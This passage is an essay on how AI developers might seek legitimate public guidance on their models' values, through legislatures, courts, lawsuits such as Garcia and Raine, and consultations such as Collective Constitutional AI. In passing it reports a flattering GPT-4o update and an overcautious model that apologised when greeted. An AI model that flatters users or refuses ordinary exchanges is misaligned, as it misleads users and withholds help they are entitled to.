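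The constitutional obstacle is therefore greatest for laws that dictate a political or moral viewpoint, and much smaller for laws on child abuse images, fraud or incident reports. It also comes from American law. The Omnibus acknowledges that its bans interfere with freedom of expression, but defends them as justified and proportionate. European courts might reject a law requiring chatbots to favour a particular party, but they apply a different text and allow more regulation of speech than American courts do.

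In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a legislature can compel, but under the communication requirement, the agent only has to seek instructions. A cargo owner's letter to a ship's master was an instruction even if the owner could not have him arrested for ignoring it. Congress could hold hearings on how chatbots should handle elections and pass a resolution with no legal force, which a developer could choose to follow. The danger is that officials who cannot order a company to change its speech may threaten it instead. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in NRA v. Vullo (2024) that the government may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on its behalf. A public, voluntary request for the legislature's opinion is much less troubling than a private call from a minister, though a company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to tell the two apart.

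A developer wins the constitutional argument by showing that the model's values are the developer's own speech, so it cannot also claim to have chosen them on the public's behalf. In the United States, the public may already have decided, through the First Amendment, to leave a chatbot's political views to speakers and their audiences.

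## Whether courts can be asked

Unlike a legislature, which can leave a question unanswered, a court normally has to decide any proper case brought before it. A developer that couldn't get an answer from Congress might therefore turn to a court. But courts mostly decide disputes that have already arisen, and a developer setting its model's values wants guidance before anyone has a complaint.

### Questions without a dispute

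US federal courts do not give advisory opinions, which are opinions on points of law that no live dispute depends on, so a company can hardly expect one. The Constitution gives these courts power over "cases" and "controversies". In the summer of 1793, with France and Britain at war, President Washington wanted to know what American neutrality required of him. His cabinet drew up 29 questions, and Thomas Jefferson, the Secretary of State, asked the justices of the Supreme Court whether they would advise. They refused because they thought judges of a final court should not settle legal questions outside a lawsuit, and federal courts still follow their example.

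The Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934 helps a little, because it lets a court state the parties' rights without ordering anybody to pay or do anything, sometimes before a party breaks a rule. In MedImmune v. Genentech (2007), a drug company could challenge a patent in court without first stopping its royalty payments and risking a lawsuit. But the company still needed a real dispute with a real opponent. A developer facing prosecution under a state law has such a dispute, as xAI did in Minnesota, and courts can grant interim relief quickly in these cases, as Anthropic found when it sued the US government in 2026. The judge then decides whether the government may do what it threatens, but not how the developer should use whatever freedom it has left.

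Some American states let their courts give advisory opinions. The highest court of Massachusetts has been required to give them since 1780, but only the governor, the governor's council and the legislature can ask for them.

Canada's governments have a similar power, called a reference. The federal cabinet can put a question to the Supreme Court of Canada without a dispute, and provincial cabinets can do the same with their own courts of appeal. In July 2003 the federal government asked whether Parliament could open marriage to same-sex couples, and whether the Charter of Rights permitted this. It later also asked whether the existing rule, which limited marriage to opposite-sex couples, was consistent with the Charter. The court replied in December 2004, seventeen months after the first request. It said that Parliament had the power and the Charter permitted the change, but it declined to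 answer the added question. Parliament then debated the change and voted for it in 2005.

A reference would suit a developer better than anything in American federal law, but a developer cannot make one itself and would have to persuade a cabinet to do so. If the marriage case is a guide, the developer would wait a year or more to learn which policies were lawful, and somebody would still have to choose among them.

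### Trustees and abandoned furniture

English law is more generous to trustees, who manage property for other people and may have to pay for mistakes themselves. A trustee in doubt can apply to the High Court for directions. The beneficiaries can take part, and the court can appoint someone to represent those who are children or not yet born. If the trustee tells the court everything relevant and follows its directions, the beneficiaries cannot later hold the trustee liable for the decision.

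Trustees have used this route for a question of values. In Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission (2022), the trustees of two charities with environmental aims asked whether they could avoid investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even if this reduced their returns. Mr Justice Michael Green approved their policy because they had weighed the likely financial loss against the conflict with the charities' purposes. He also warned trustees to be careful about excluding investments on purely moral grounds, since a charity's supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree about moral issues.

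The judge did not choose the investments. When trustees ask a court to approve a major decision, the court checks that they have the power to make it, that they have considered it properly, and that reasonable trustees could have reached the same view. Trustees can also hand the whole decision to the court, for instance when they have a conflict of interest. An AI company deciding whether to sell erotica also has an obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot hand the decision to a court.

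People left holding other people's belongings once had no way to ask a court either. In Sachs v Miklos (1948), a householder had stored a man's furniture free of charge and lost touch with him. When the householder needed the room, he wrote to the owner twice, heard nothing and sold the furniture. The owner reappeared after prices had risen and sued. The Court of Appeal rejected a defence of agency of necessity because there had been no emergency.

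Parliament has since given people in that position a procedure. Under sections 12 and 13 of the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, it works roughly as follows:

1. The keeper sends the owner a written notice that identifies the goods, states where they are and gives a date after which he intends to sell them.
2. He allows the owner a reasonable opportunity to collect them, and at least three months if he is claiming money owed on the goods.
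3. If he cannot find the owner to give notice, he must first have taken reasonable steps to do so.
4. He may then sell, and the buyer gets a title that is good against the owner.
5. He owes the owner the proceeds, less the costs of sale and any charges due on the goods.

A keeper who wants more certainty can ask a court to authorise the sale first. The court's decision is conclusive against the owner, subject to any appeal.

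With this procedure, the householder would not have needed an emergency. The authority to act comes from the Act or the court rather than from necessity, so it no longer matters whether the goods were about to perish. The procedure also weakens the excuse of anyone who ignores it, because a keeper who could have sent a notice and waited three months can hardly say that he had no practicable way to ask.

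Judges sometimes create a way for people to ask a court in advance. In Re F, the House of Lords also said that, as a matter of good practice, doctors should ask a court to declare a sterilisation like the woman's lawful before performing it. If an operation can wait for a hearing, doctors do not have to rely on their own judgement that it is necessary.

### A route for developers

No court has a comparable procedure for AI developers. Parliament or an American state could create one, and English courts already have a model. The Financial Markets Test Case Scheme lets parties bring a question of general importance to the High Court even if neither has yet wronged the other. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, thousands of them disagreed with their insurers about whether their policies covered the losses. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry, used the scheme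 to argue the policyholders' side against eight insurers. It filed its claim on 9 June, and the High Court ruled on 15 September. The UK Supreme Court gave the final ruling the following January, just over seven months after the claim began.

So a court can answer a general question within months if a procedure exists for asking it. Under a similar scheme, a developer could publish a proposed passage of its values document, and a public body could argue in court for the people the passage would affect. Congress would struggle to give federal courts this role because of the rule against advisory opinions, but that rule does not bind state courts.

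The harder problem is that a judge would have no text to interpret. In the insurance case the court had the wording of the policies, and in Butler-Sloss it had the purposes of the charities, but the public has never given AI developers a comparable document. A judge asked how a model should discuss abortion would have to rely on his own opinion, which has no better claim than the developer's to represent the public.

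A court could do more once a legislature had written the law, because the legislature would already have made the main choice and the court would only have to explain it. For example, before California's SB 1119 begins to apply, a developer could usefully ask a court what counts as "excessive" flattery of a minor, instead of finding out when a child's parents sue.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

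American courts now mostly consider these questions after someone has died. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after long conversations with a chatbot based on a character from Game of Thrones. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), her claims included product liability and wrongful death, and Judge Anne Conway issued the first major ruling in the case on 21 May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued.

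The parties used nearly half of that time. According to the filings that Garcia (2025) attached to her US Senate testimony, she amended her complaint on 9 November and the company asked the judge to dismiss it on 24 January. Conway then took just under four months to rule.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would give her a legal claim. Conway let most of the case go ahead. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. MTSU's Free Speech Center notes that claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the chatbot survived. MLex reported that her refusal to treat the chatbot's words as speech was provisional and that both sides would probably have argued the point again before trial.

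Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes her as ruling that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. Each is partly right, because she treated the app as a product for the purposes of the motion, but only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

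The court could have examined the chatbot's values more closely. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company objected to Garcia's request, in addition to money, for an order that would fundamentally change how its chatbots worked. To grant it, a judge would have had to decide how a chatbot should behave with a lonely teenager. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. While the lawsuit was pending, Character.AI had announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, so the company changed its policy without a ruling from the judge.

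A settlement can be the best outcome for a grieving family, but it leaves the legal question unanswered for everyone else. A higher court might have answered it sooner if the company could have appealed at once. But a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out.

### Raine v. OpenAI

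Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines argue, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one test for a defect, which is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

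This case comes closer than Garcia's to being about a values document. In an amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, but in May 2024 told them to stay in the conversation. Reasonable people can disagree about which instruction is better, because refusing to talk may leave a desperate person alone, and continuing may do harm over hundreds of messages.

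The court has been slow to reach that question. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for their cases and the Raines' to proceed together before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together twelve cases, put them all on hold, and barred further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over.

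Coordination is useful because it keeps judges from deciding the same point differently, and OpenAI did not start the process. But a developer that favours a procedure which pauses a case should hesitate to complain that courts take too long.

By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Fifteen months after the Raines sued, a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside the strict rules for defective products. If Schulman agrees, the families can still argue negligence. Neither answer would settle what a chatbot should do when somebody mentions suicide.

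A related federal case shows that a fairly quick ruling may settle little. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sued OpenAI in December 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the case to continue, deciding only that it could run alongside a state lawsuit by the mother's estate.

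These dates understate the wait for an answer because they start when somebody sued. By then, ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years and Character.AI for two. A developer cannot put its question to a court in this way until a user or bystander has been harmed and found a lawyer, so it has little control over when it asks. An authoritative answer takes even longer. National Law Review expects the main questions in the San Francisco cases to reach the appeal courts before the end of the decade. That would be too late for most of the value decisions a developer faces, even at the pace of the EU AI Act.

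### How far judges already choose values

Speed aside, many lawyers think courts are the wrong body to choose among lawful values. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a well-known argument for this in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He compared some problems, which he called polycentric, to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Courts handle these problems badly because they hear evidence and argument from the parties, and most of the people the decision affects are not parties.

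A model's values form a web of this kind. Suppose a judge ordered ChatGPT to end any conversation that mentions suicide. The order might have protected Adam Raine, but it would also cut off people who were not in court, such as a nurse looking up warning signs, a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide, and perhaps another teenager who would have accepted help.

The counterargument is that judges make choices like this all the time when they rule on the duty of care. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and about two months later he did. Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held in Tarasoff v. Regents (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the victim if they know, or ought to know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. The judges had to decide whether a stranger's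 safety should outweigh a patient's confidences, which is a question of values.

AI developers now face the same question. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have sued OpenAI in California, and the company told the court in November 2026 that it should not be held to a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the judge disagrees, the ruling will help settle when a developer must report what a user has typed in private.

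Tarasoff is good evidence that courts can answer value questions, but nearly seven years passed between the killing and the final ruling, and California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. The ruling also set only a minimum for what therapists must do about a dangerous patient, and didn't cover whether to be warm or blunt with the others. Courts rule only on the parts of a values document that can get somebody killed or badly hurt. A user who dislikes ChatGPT's account of abortion, or its joke about his religion, has no injury that a court would recognise.

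Judges also try to avoid ruling on content. In June 2026 a Californian judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that she separated liability for a platform's design from liability for what people post on it. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because training it to flatter is a design choice by its developer, but the flattery itself is content. If the distinction holds, courts will have more to say about how a model treats its users than about its opinions.

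Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims. California sued in November, calling the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Because voters elected them, the attorneys general who brought these cases have a better claim to speak for the public than a private plaintiff does.

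Some of their demands would be hard for a court to handle. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this would have to decide which values count as human when people disagree, and judges in different states could reach different answers.

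A jury may decide the San Francisco cases. Under a second Californian test for defective products, jurors can find a design defective unless the manufacturer proves that its risks do not outweigh its benefits. That is close to asking members of the public, chosen partly by lot, whether OpenAI was right to keep its model talking. The jurors would hear weeks of evidence first, but all of it would concern people who had already been harmed.

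## Whether the public can be consulted directly

A developer can recruit members of the public and ask them how a chatbot should behave, without waiting for a lawsuit. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all done so, which shows that the public can be consulted directly. It is still unclear whether the companies asked the right people in time, and whether the answers carried any authority.

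### A thousand Americans and a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) sets out the method step by step, and Anthropic's blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls involved.

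A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trial runs without this filter, confused participants submitted statements unrelated to AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants could add statements after voting on 30. The group wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant.

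CIP then moderated the statements, leaving 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and anything it thought irrelevant or technically infeasible. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots at the time had no way to report anything.

The organisers wanted rules that people of different outlooks could all support. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, whose members tended to vote alike. It then gave each statement s a score for group-aware consensus:

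GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The first term is the estimated chance that a random member of group A agrees with the statement, and the second is the same for group B. If 85 per cent of each group agree, the score is about 0.72. If 95 per cent of A and half of B agree, the score is only 0.48, even if A is so large that most participants agree with the statement. The organisers worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

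This rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also excludes statements that divide people. The rejected statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The method therefore produced its clearest results on the questions where Anthropic least needed help. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve any conflict between the chosen principles.

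Researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. Early versions put so much weight on harmlessness that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. The finished models scored about the same in mathematics and language. The public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the organisers thought the public constitution's principle on disability might explain the large improvement on that dimension.

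The two models hardly differed politically, and both were closer to liberal than to conservative opinion. Rules from a representative sample of the public did not produce a model with representative views, perhaps because those rules stressed impartiality and the model often declined to give an opinion.

Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (December 2023) makes clear that the company kept its own constitution for Claude. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle from the project on respect for disability rights. About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's, so the company could have adopted many more.

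### What other developers asked

OpenAI paid outsiders to design consultations. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, so the grant came to at most $200 per participant, including the cost of building the software. OpenAI said it did not intend the results to be binding.

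According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team got Americans to agree on guidelines for subjects as divisive as vaccine information, and more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each guideline. This is some evidence that a divided public can still agree on an answer. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

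OpenAI then set up its own team, which consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers used these disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. One of the changes concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

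Meta chose a method with more discussion, Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Democracy Technologies reports that the method has been used in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) describes a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide chatbots. A year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta said its forums could provide insights for its products and policies, but that statement did not commit it to following the results.

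Taiwan's government has also used the method. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, selected about 450 of the people who volunteered, and brought them together online for a day to discuss how large platforms should use AI against false information. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring big platforms to verify their advertisers. Audrey Tang, digital minister when the assembly met, has credited it with shaping the law. Scam advertisements were already a notorious problem, so legislators might well have acted anyway. The assembly discussed platforms rather than a chatbot's values, but the government that called it could turn its conclusions into law.

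Anthropic ran the largest exercise. For a week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked people what they would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, and how its development might go against their values. About 12 per cent complained that AI was too restricted, and 11 per cent that it was too agreeable. The interviewer did not ask anyone to choose between policies, such as whether Claude should give its opinion on abortion. Anthropic said the interviews would inform how it builds Claude and prompt further research.

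Finally, Anthropic (2026) published the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans by the polling company YouGov. This time Anthropic wanted to hear from people who do not use AI as well as those who do.

### How long an answer takes

| Consultation | When people took part | When results came out | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | October 2023 | One principle in Claude's constitution |
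| OpenAI's grants | Due between July and October 2023 | January 2024 | A new team at OpenAI |
| Meta's forum on chatbots | October 2023 | April 2024 | Advice to Meta |
| Taiwan's assembly | March 2024 | 2024 | Contribution to a law on fraud |
| Meta's forum on agents | October 2024 | April 2025 | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | By August 2025 | August 2025 | Some changes to the Model Spec |
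| Anthropic Public Record | November to December 2025 | June 2026 | A baseline for later surveys |
| Anthropic's interviews | One week in December 2025 | March 2026 | Further research |

Members of the public answered within days or weeks, but the companies and their partners then took three to six months to publish what most respondents had said.

OpenAI's grants show that organisers can work faster. Each team had 14 weeks, from 14 July to 20 October 2023, to build a prototype, consult at least 500 people and report. OpenAI's own project probably took longer. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. If these were part of the same work, more than six months passed before the company published its results.

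Training a model on the public's replies takes additional time. CIP started its programme of public assemblies in 2023, and Anthropic announced the trained model that October, so the project took less than ten months, including the failed early models. The disability principle reached a product about five months later. Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the model without close help from the method's inventors, so an outside body could not easily have done this part without the company.

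A consultation would therefore probably take about six months from question to published answer, and nine months to a year to affect a model on sale. A developer with a standing panel could probably get an answer in about three months, and apply it sooner if changing the model's standing instructions was enough. Consultation would still have been too slow to help OpenAI on the weekend of the flattering GPT-4o update, but Anthropic had time for several consultations in the 32 months before it replaced its first list of principles.

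Unlike legislation, direct consultation lets a developer start when it likes and ask the public about details that no legislature would put in a bill. It is not much faster than legislating, since California passed SB 53 in about eight months.

### Whether a machine can speed up deliberation

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people find common ground, in a study that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2024. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair public discussion can lead people to agreement. It worked with small groups in Britain, in five steps:

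1. Each person writes a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group chooses again.

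More than 5,000 people took part in the research. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority view.

The result is encouraging but modest, at 56 per cent. The participants never talked to one another, and the machine did not check their facts or keep them on topic. It makes deliberation cheaper and easier to expand, because thousands of groups could deliberate at once without a trained mediator for each. It saves less time than it seems to, because the discussion itself was already short (Taiwan's assembly took a day).

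AI could save more time by analysing the answers, but this has drawbacks. OpenAI used a model to propose changes to the Model Spec from participants' rankings, and compared its proposals with those of a human researcher. In one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. A developer also has a conflict of interest when its own model summarises what the public wants from it. Some participants in the grant projects were nervous about AI writing policy. One team found that people trusted the process more when experts checked the model's drafts or participants had a final vote.

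### Whether a sample is the public

Anthropic's 80,508 interviews are a weak guide to public opinion, because the company invited only its own users, and those with something to say were the most likely to accept. The Public Record survey found less worry among people who use AI at work every day. Of these, 54 per cent worried that it would lead to job losses, against 70 per cent of those who don't use it. The gap was just as wide for the fear that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, at 46 per cent against 62. But daily users were about as likely as the public as a whole to want the government involved in AI, at 74 per cent against 71.

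A well-chosen sample of a thousand people can measure national opinion to within about three percentage points. But not every participant in Collective Constitutional AI voted on every statement. The 275 surviving statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, which gives a margin of error of about eight points even if the participants are treated as a random sample. The margin is wider within group A or group B. With a different sample, statements that scored just above or below 0.723 could easily have fallen on the other side of it.

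These are technical faults, and money can fix them. A harder question is whether people outside the sample have any reason to accept its answer. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that they do not. She criticizes the use of mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question and give a considered view. Some reformers want these groups to make binding decisions.

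Lafont argues that a random sample's opinions resemble the population's, and are no better informed, until the sample deliberates. Deliberation may make them much better informed, but they are then no longer the population's opinions. In Meta's forum on chatbots, for example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who had never used ChatGPT were warier at first than those who had, for instance about letting chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, both groups had moved away from their original positions and closer to each other, while people who hadn't taken part had presumably not changed their views.

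Suppose a mini-public decides that chatbots may joke about religion. A woman who was not chosen for it has to live with a rule she might reject, made by people who heard arguments she hasn't. She can't question them or vote them out. Somebody of her age, sex and income took part, but that person may not share her faith. Lafont calls accepting such a rule blind deference, and thinks it is incompatible with self-government. Lafont still sees a use for mini-publics if they address their conclusions to other citizens, for example by challenging a settled opinion or raising a question before most people have thought about it.

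Fishkin replies that a good deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had the chance to consider the matter properly, which gives officials a reason to listen. That is true, but it makes the result advice, which Lafont does not object to.

Mark Warren and John Gastil, two scholars of deliberation, point out that citizens already rely on the judgement of parties, newspapers and friends. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures and written a page on each for the official voters' pamphlet. A voter who trusts the panel more than the campaigns can defer to it without doing so blindly, because she knows how the panel worked and still casts her own vote.

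The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes furthest. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she thinks a lottery is more democratic than an election in one respect, since everyone has an equal chance of being picked, while few people could ever win a seat. The public can give the members authority by voting to set up the system. Lafont could still object that nobody can remove the members for deciding badly. But people accept the verdicts of juries they did not choose, because they can change the law that created juries.

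Landemore's reply is persuasive for a mini-public that citizens or their representatives have authorised. It does not help a developer that recruits its own, because a developer cannot appoint the public's representatives and then claim to have the public's instructions.

Ireland's consultation on abortion is an example of one with proper authority. Parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a chairwoman, which first met in October 2016 and voted the following April to recommend much wider access to abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The process took 19 months from first meeting to referendum, on a subject that politicians had avoided for decades.

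A developer's own sample is still evidence of what the public wants, so a developer that consults one and follows it has a better claim to good faith than one that guesses. When no legislature can answer a question, such as one that affects the whole world, a sample may be the best evidence anyone can get before the deadline.

### Advice and instructions

An agent who asks for instructions is offering to follow them. The planner Sherry Arnstein made a similar point about American city governments in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She placed consultation on the fourth of eight rungs and classed it as tokenism if nothing obliged officials to act on what they heard.

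By that standard, the companies' consultations are all low on the ladder. OpenAI picked the prompts, and its reviewers decided what to do about the answers. It acknowledged that it was less likely to accept a change to a higher-priority rule in the Spec, and that it had not asked participants whether its proposals reflected what they meant. Collective Constitutional AI gave people the most control over the agenda, since they could write their own statements, but CIP decided which statements to keep and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. Huang and colleagues were careful not to claim that their participants spoke for the American public.

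A company can have good reasons for setting aside the public's answer. OpenAI noted that people had judged each case separately, and might have approved of erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence. But a company can include such trade-offs in its questions. Seven weeks after OpenAI published that caveat, Sam Altman announced erotica for verified adults. A thousand people had been willing to rank answers for OpenAI, and it could have asked them about this policy, including its age checks.

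Some companies have agreed to be bound by outsiders' decisions. In 2009 Facebook promised that user votes on changes to its policies would be binding if 30 per cent of users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes, and users voted on the proposal that December. About 88 per cent of voters opposed it, but fewer than 700,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, so Facebook went ahead. Facebook's threshold would have required some 300 million people to vote on a legal document. Its later experiment, the Oversight Board, went better. Since 2020 the board has made decisions about individual posts that the company, now called Meta, has agreed to carry out, although the board's advice on general policy is not binding.

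A developer could make a similar promise about a value decision. Before asking, it would say which decision depended on the result and how large a majority would settle it. An independent body would write the question. If the company could veto illegal or dangerous answers, it would have to publish its reasons for doing so. This would still not give the people sampled authority over everyone else, but it would stop the company from repeating the question until it got the answer it wanted.

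The Public Record survey asked Americans who should decide. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The figure was 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. This distrust makes it hard for a company to assume that the public has tacitly left such decisions to it, though it does not show what the company's model should say about abortion.

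### Research on people who cannot consent

American medicine has a rule for a case in which the people affected cannot be asked in time but their community can. A patient with a severe head injury may need treatment within minutes, and doctors cannot find out which emergency treatment works best unless they test it on such patients. Since 1996 a regulation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some of these trials to go ahead without individual consent. An ethics committee, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in the trial, must first find that:

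- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients cannot consent because of their condition, and the treatment has to begin before anyone can reach a person with legal authority to consent for them;
- researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance;
- taking part might directly benefit the patients, and the risks are reasonable;
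- researchers could not practicably carry out the trial if they needed consent from everyone.

The regulation also requires researchers to compare reply time with a deadline. They must work out how long they can wait before treatment would come too late, and use that time to try to reach someone who can consent, or at least a relative who might object.

Even when these conditions are met, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publish the plans and risks before they start, and the results when they finish. A public meeting cannot consent to an operation on somebody else's behalf. The committee may approve a trial that some residents dislike, but it hears their objections while it can still change or reject the plan.

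A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, illustrates the limits of such permission. From 2003, ambulance crews in several American cities gave it to badly bleeding patients, after public meetings and an offer of bracelets for anyone who wanted to refuse in advance. Patients could continue to receive it for up to 12 hours after reaching hospital. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected that hospitals have real blood, so using an unproven substitute was no longer justified once patients arrived. Lord Goff had set a similar limit for surgeons whose patients will soon wake.

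The regulation requires a researcher who cannot ask an unconscious patient to have asked the community months before, because he knew that such patients would come. The same reasoning undermines an AI developer's defence that it could not consult anyone in the middle of an emergency, even if that is true.

### Asking before the question is urgent

AI developers have nothing like the independent committee that enforces the regulation, but they could copy its timing. A developer would keep a public list of value questions it expects to face, put each one to a suitable group before any model depends on the answer, and publish the answer and how it responded. The list might include what a model should do in the last weeks before an election, whether it may keep talking to somebody who mentions suicide, and when the company should withdraw an update that many users like but that seems to be harming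 some of them.

OpenAI foresaw several such questions. In May 2023 it gave grant applicants a list that included when AI assistants should offer emotional support, how they should respond to questions about the views of public figures, whether they should give medical advice, and which kinds of content their makers should limit. The flattering version of GPT-4o came out 23 months later. If the public takes six months to a year to reply, OpenAI could have asked about emotional support and flattery at least once, and probably twice, in that time.

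People asked in advance find it hard to judge a technology they have not used, and if opinions can shift from day to day, an answer from 2023 may be out of date by 2025. So each question should describe a concrete case with its trade-offs, and each answer should have an expiry date. The public seems to support regular updates. In one of the grant projects, an average of 85 per cent of participants supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI's abilities change.

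Lafont can also accept this use of mini-publics, since a panel that reports on a question two years early gives everyone else time to argue about it and legislators time to act. At the price of OpenAI's grants, ten consultations a year would cost a million dollars, which a large developer can afford.

Whoever draws up the list should hesitate to drop a question just because it is irrelevant to current models. In 2023, in a consultation that one of OpenAI's competitors paid for, a member of the public submitted the statement that a chatbot should report illegal activity. CIP had a sensible reason to remove it, since chatbots could not do this at the time. By November 2026, OpenAI was in a Californian court over much the same issue, disputing whether it had to warn the authorities about a user's threats of violence.

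## What follows when the answer is silence or refusal

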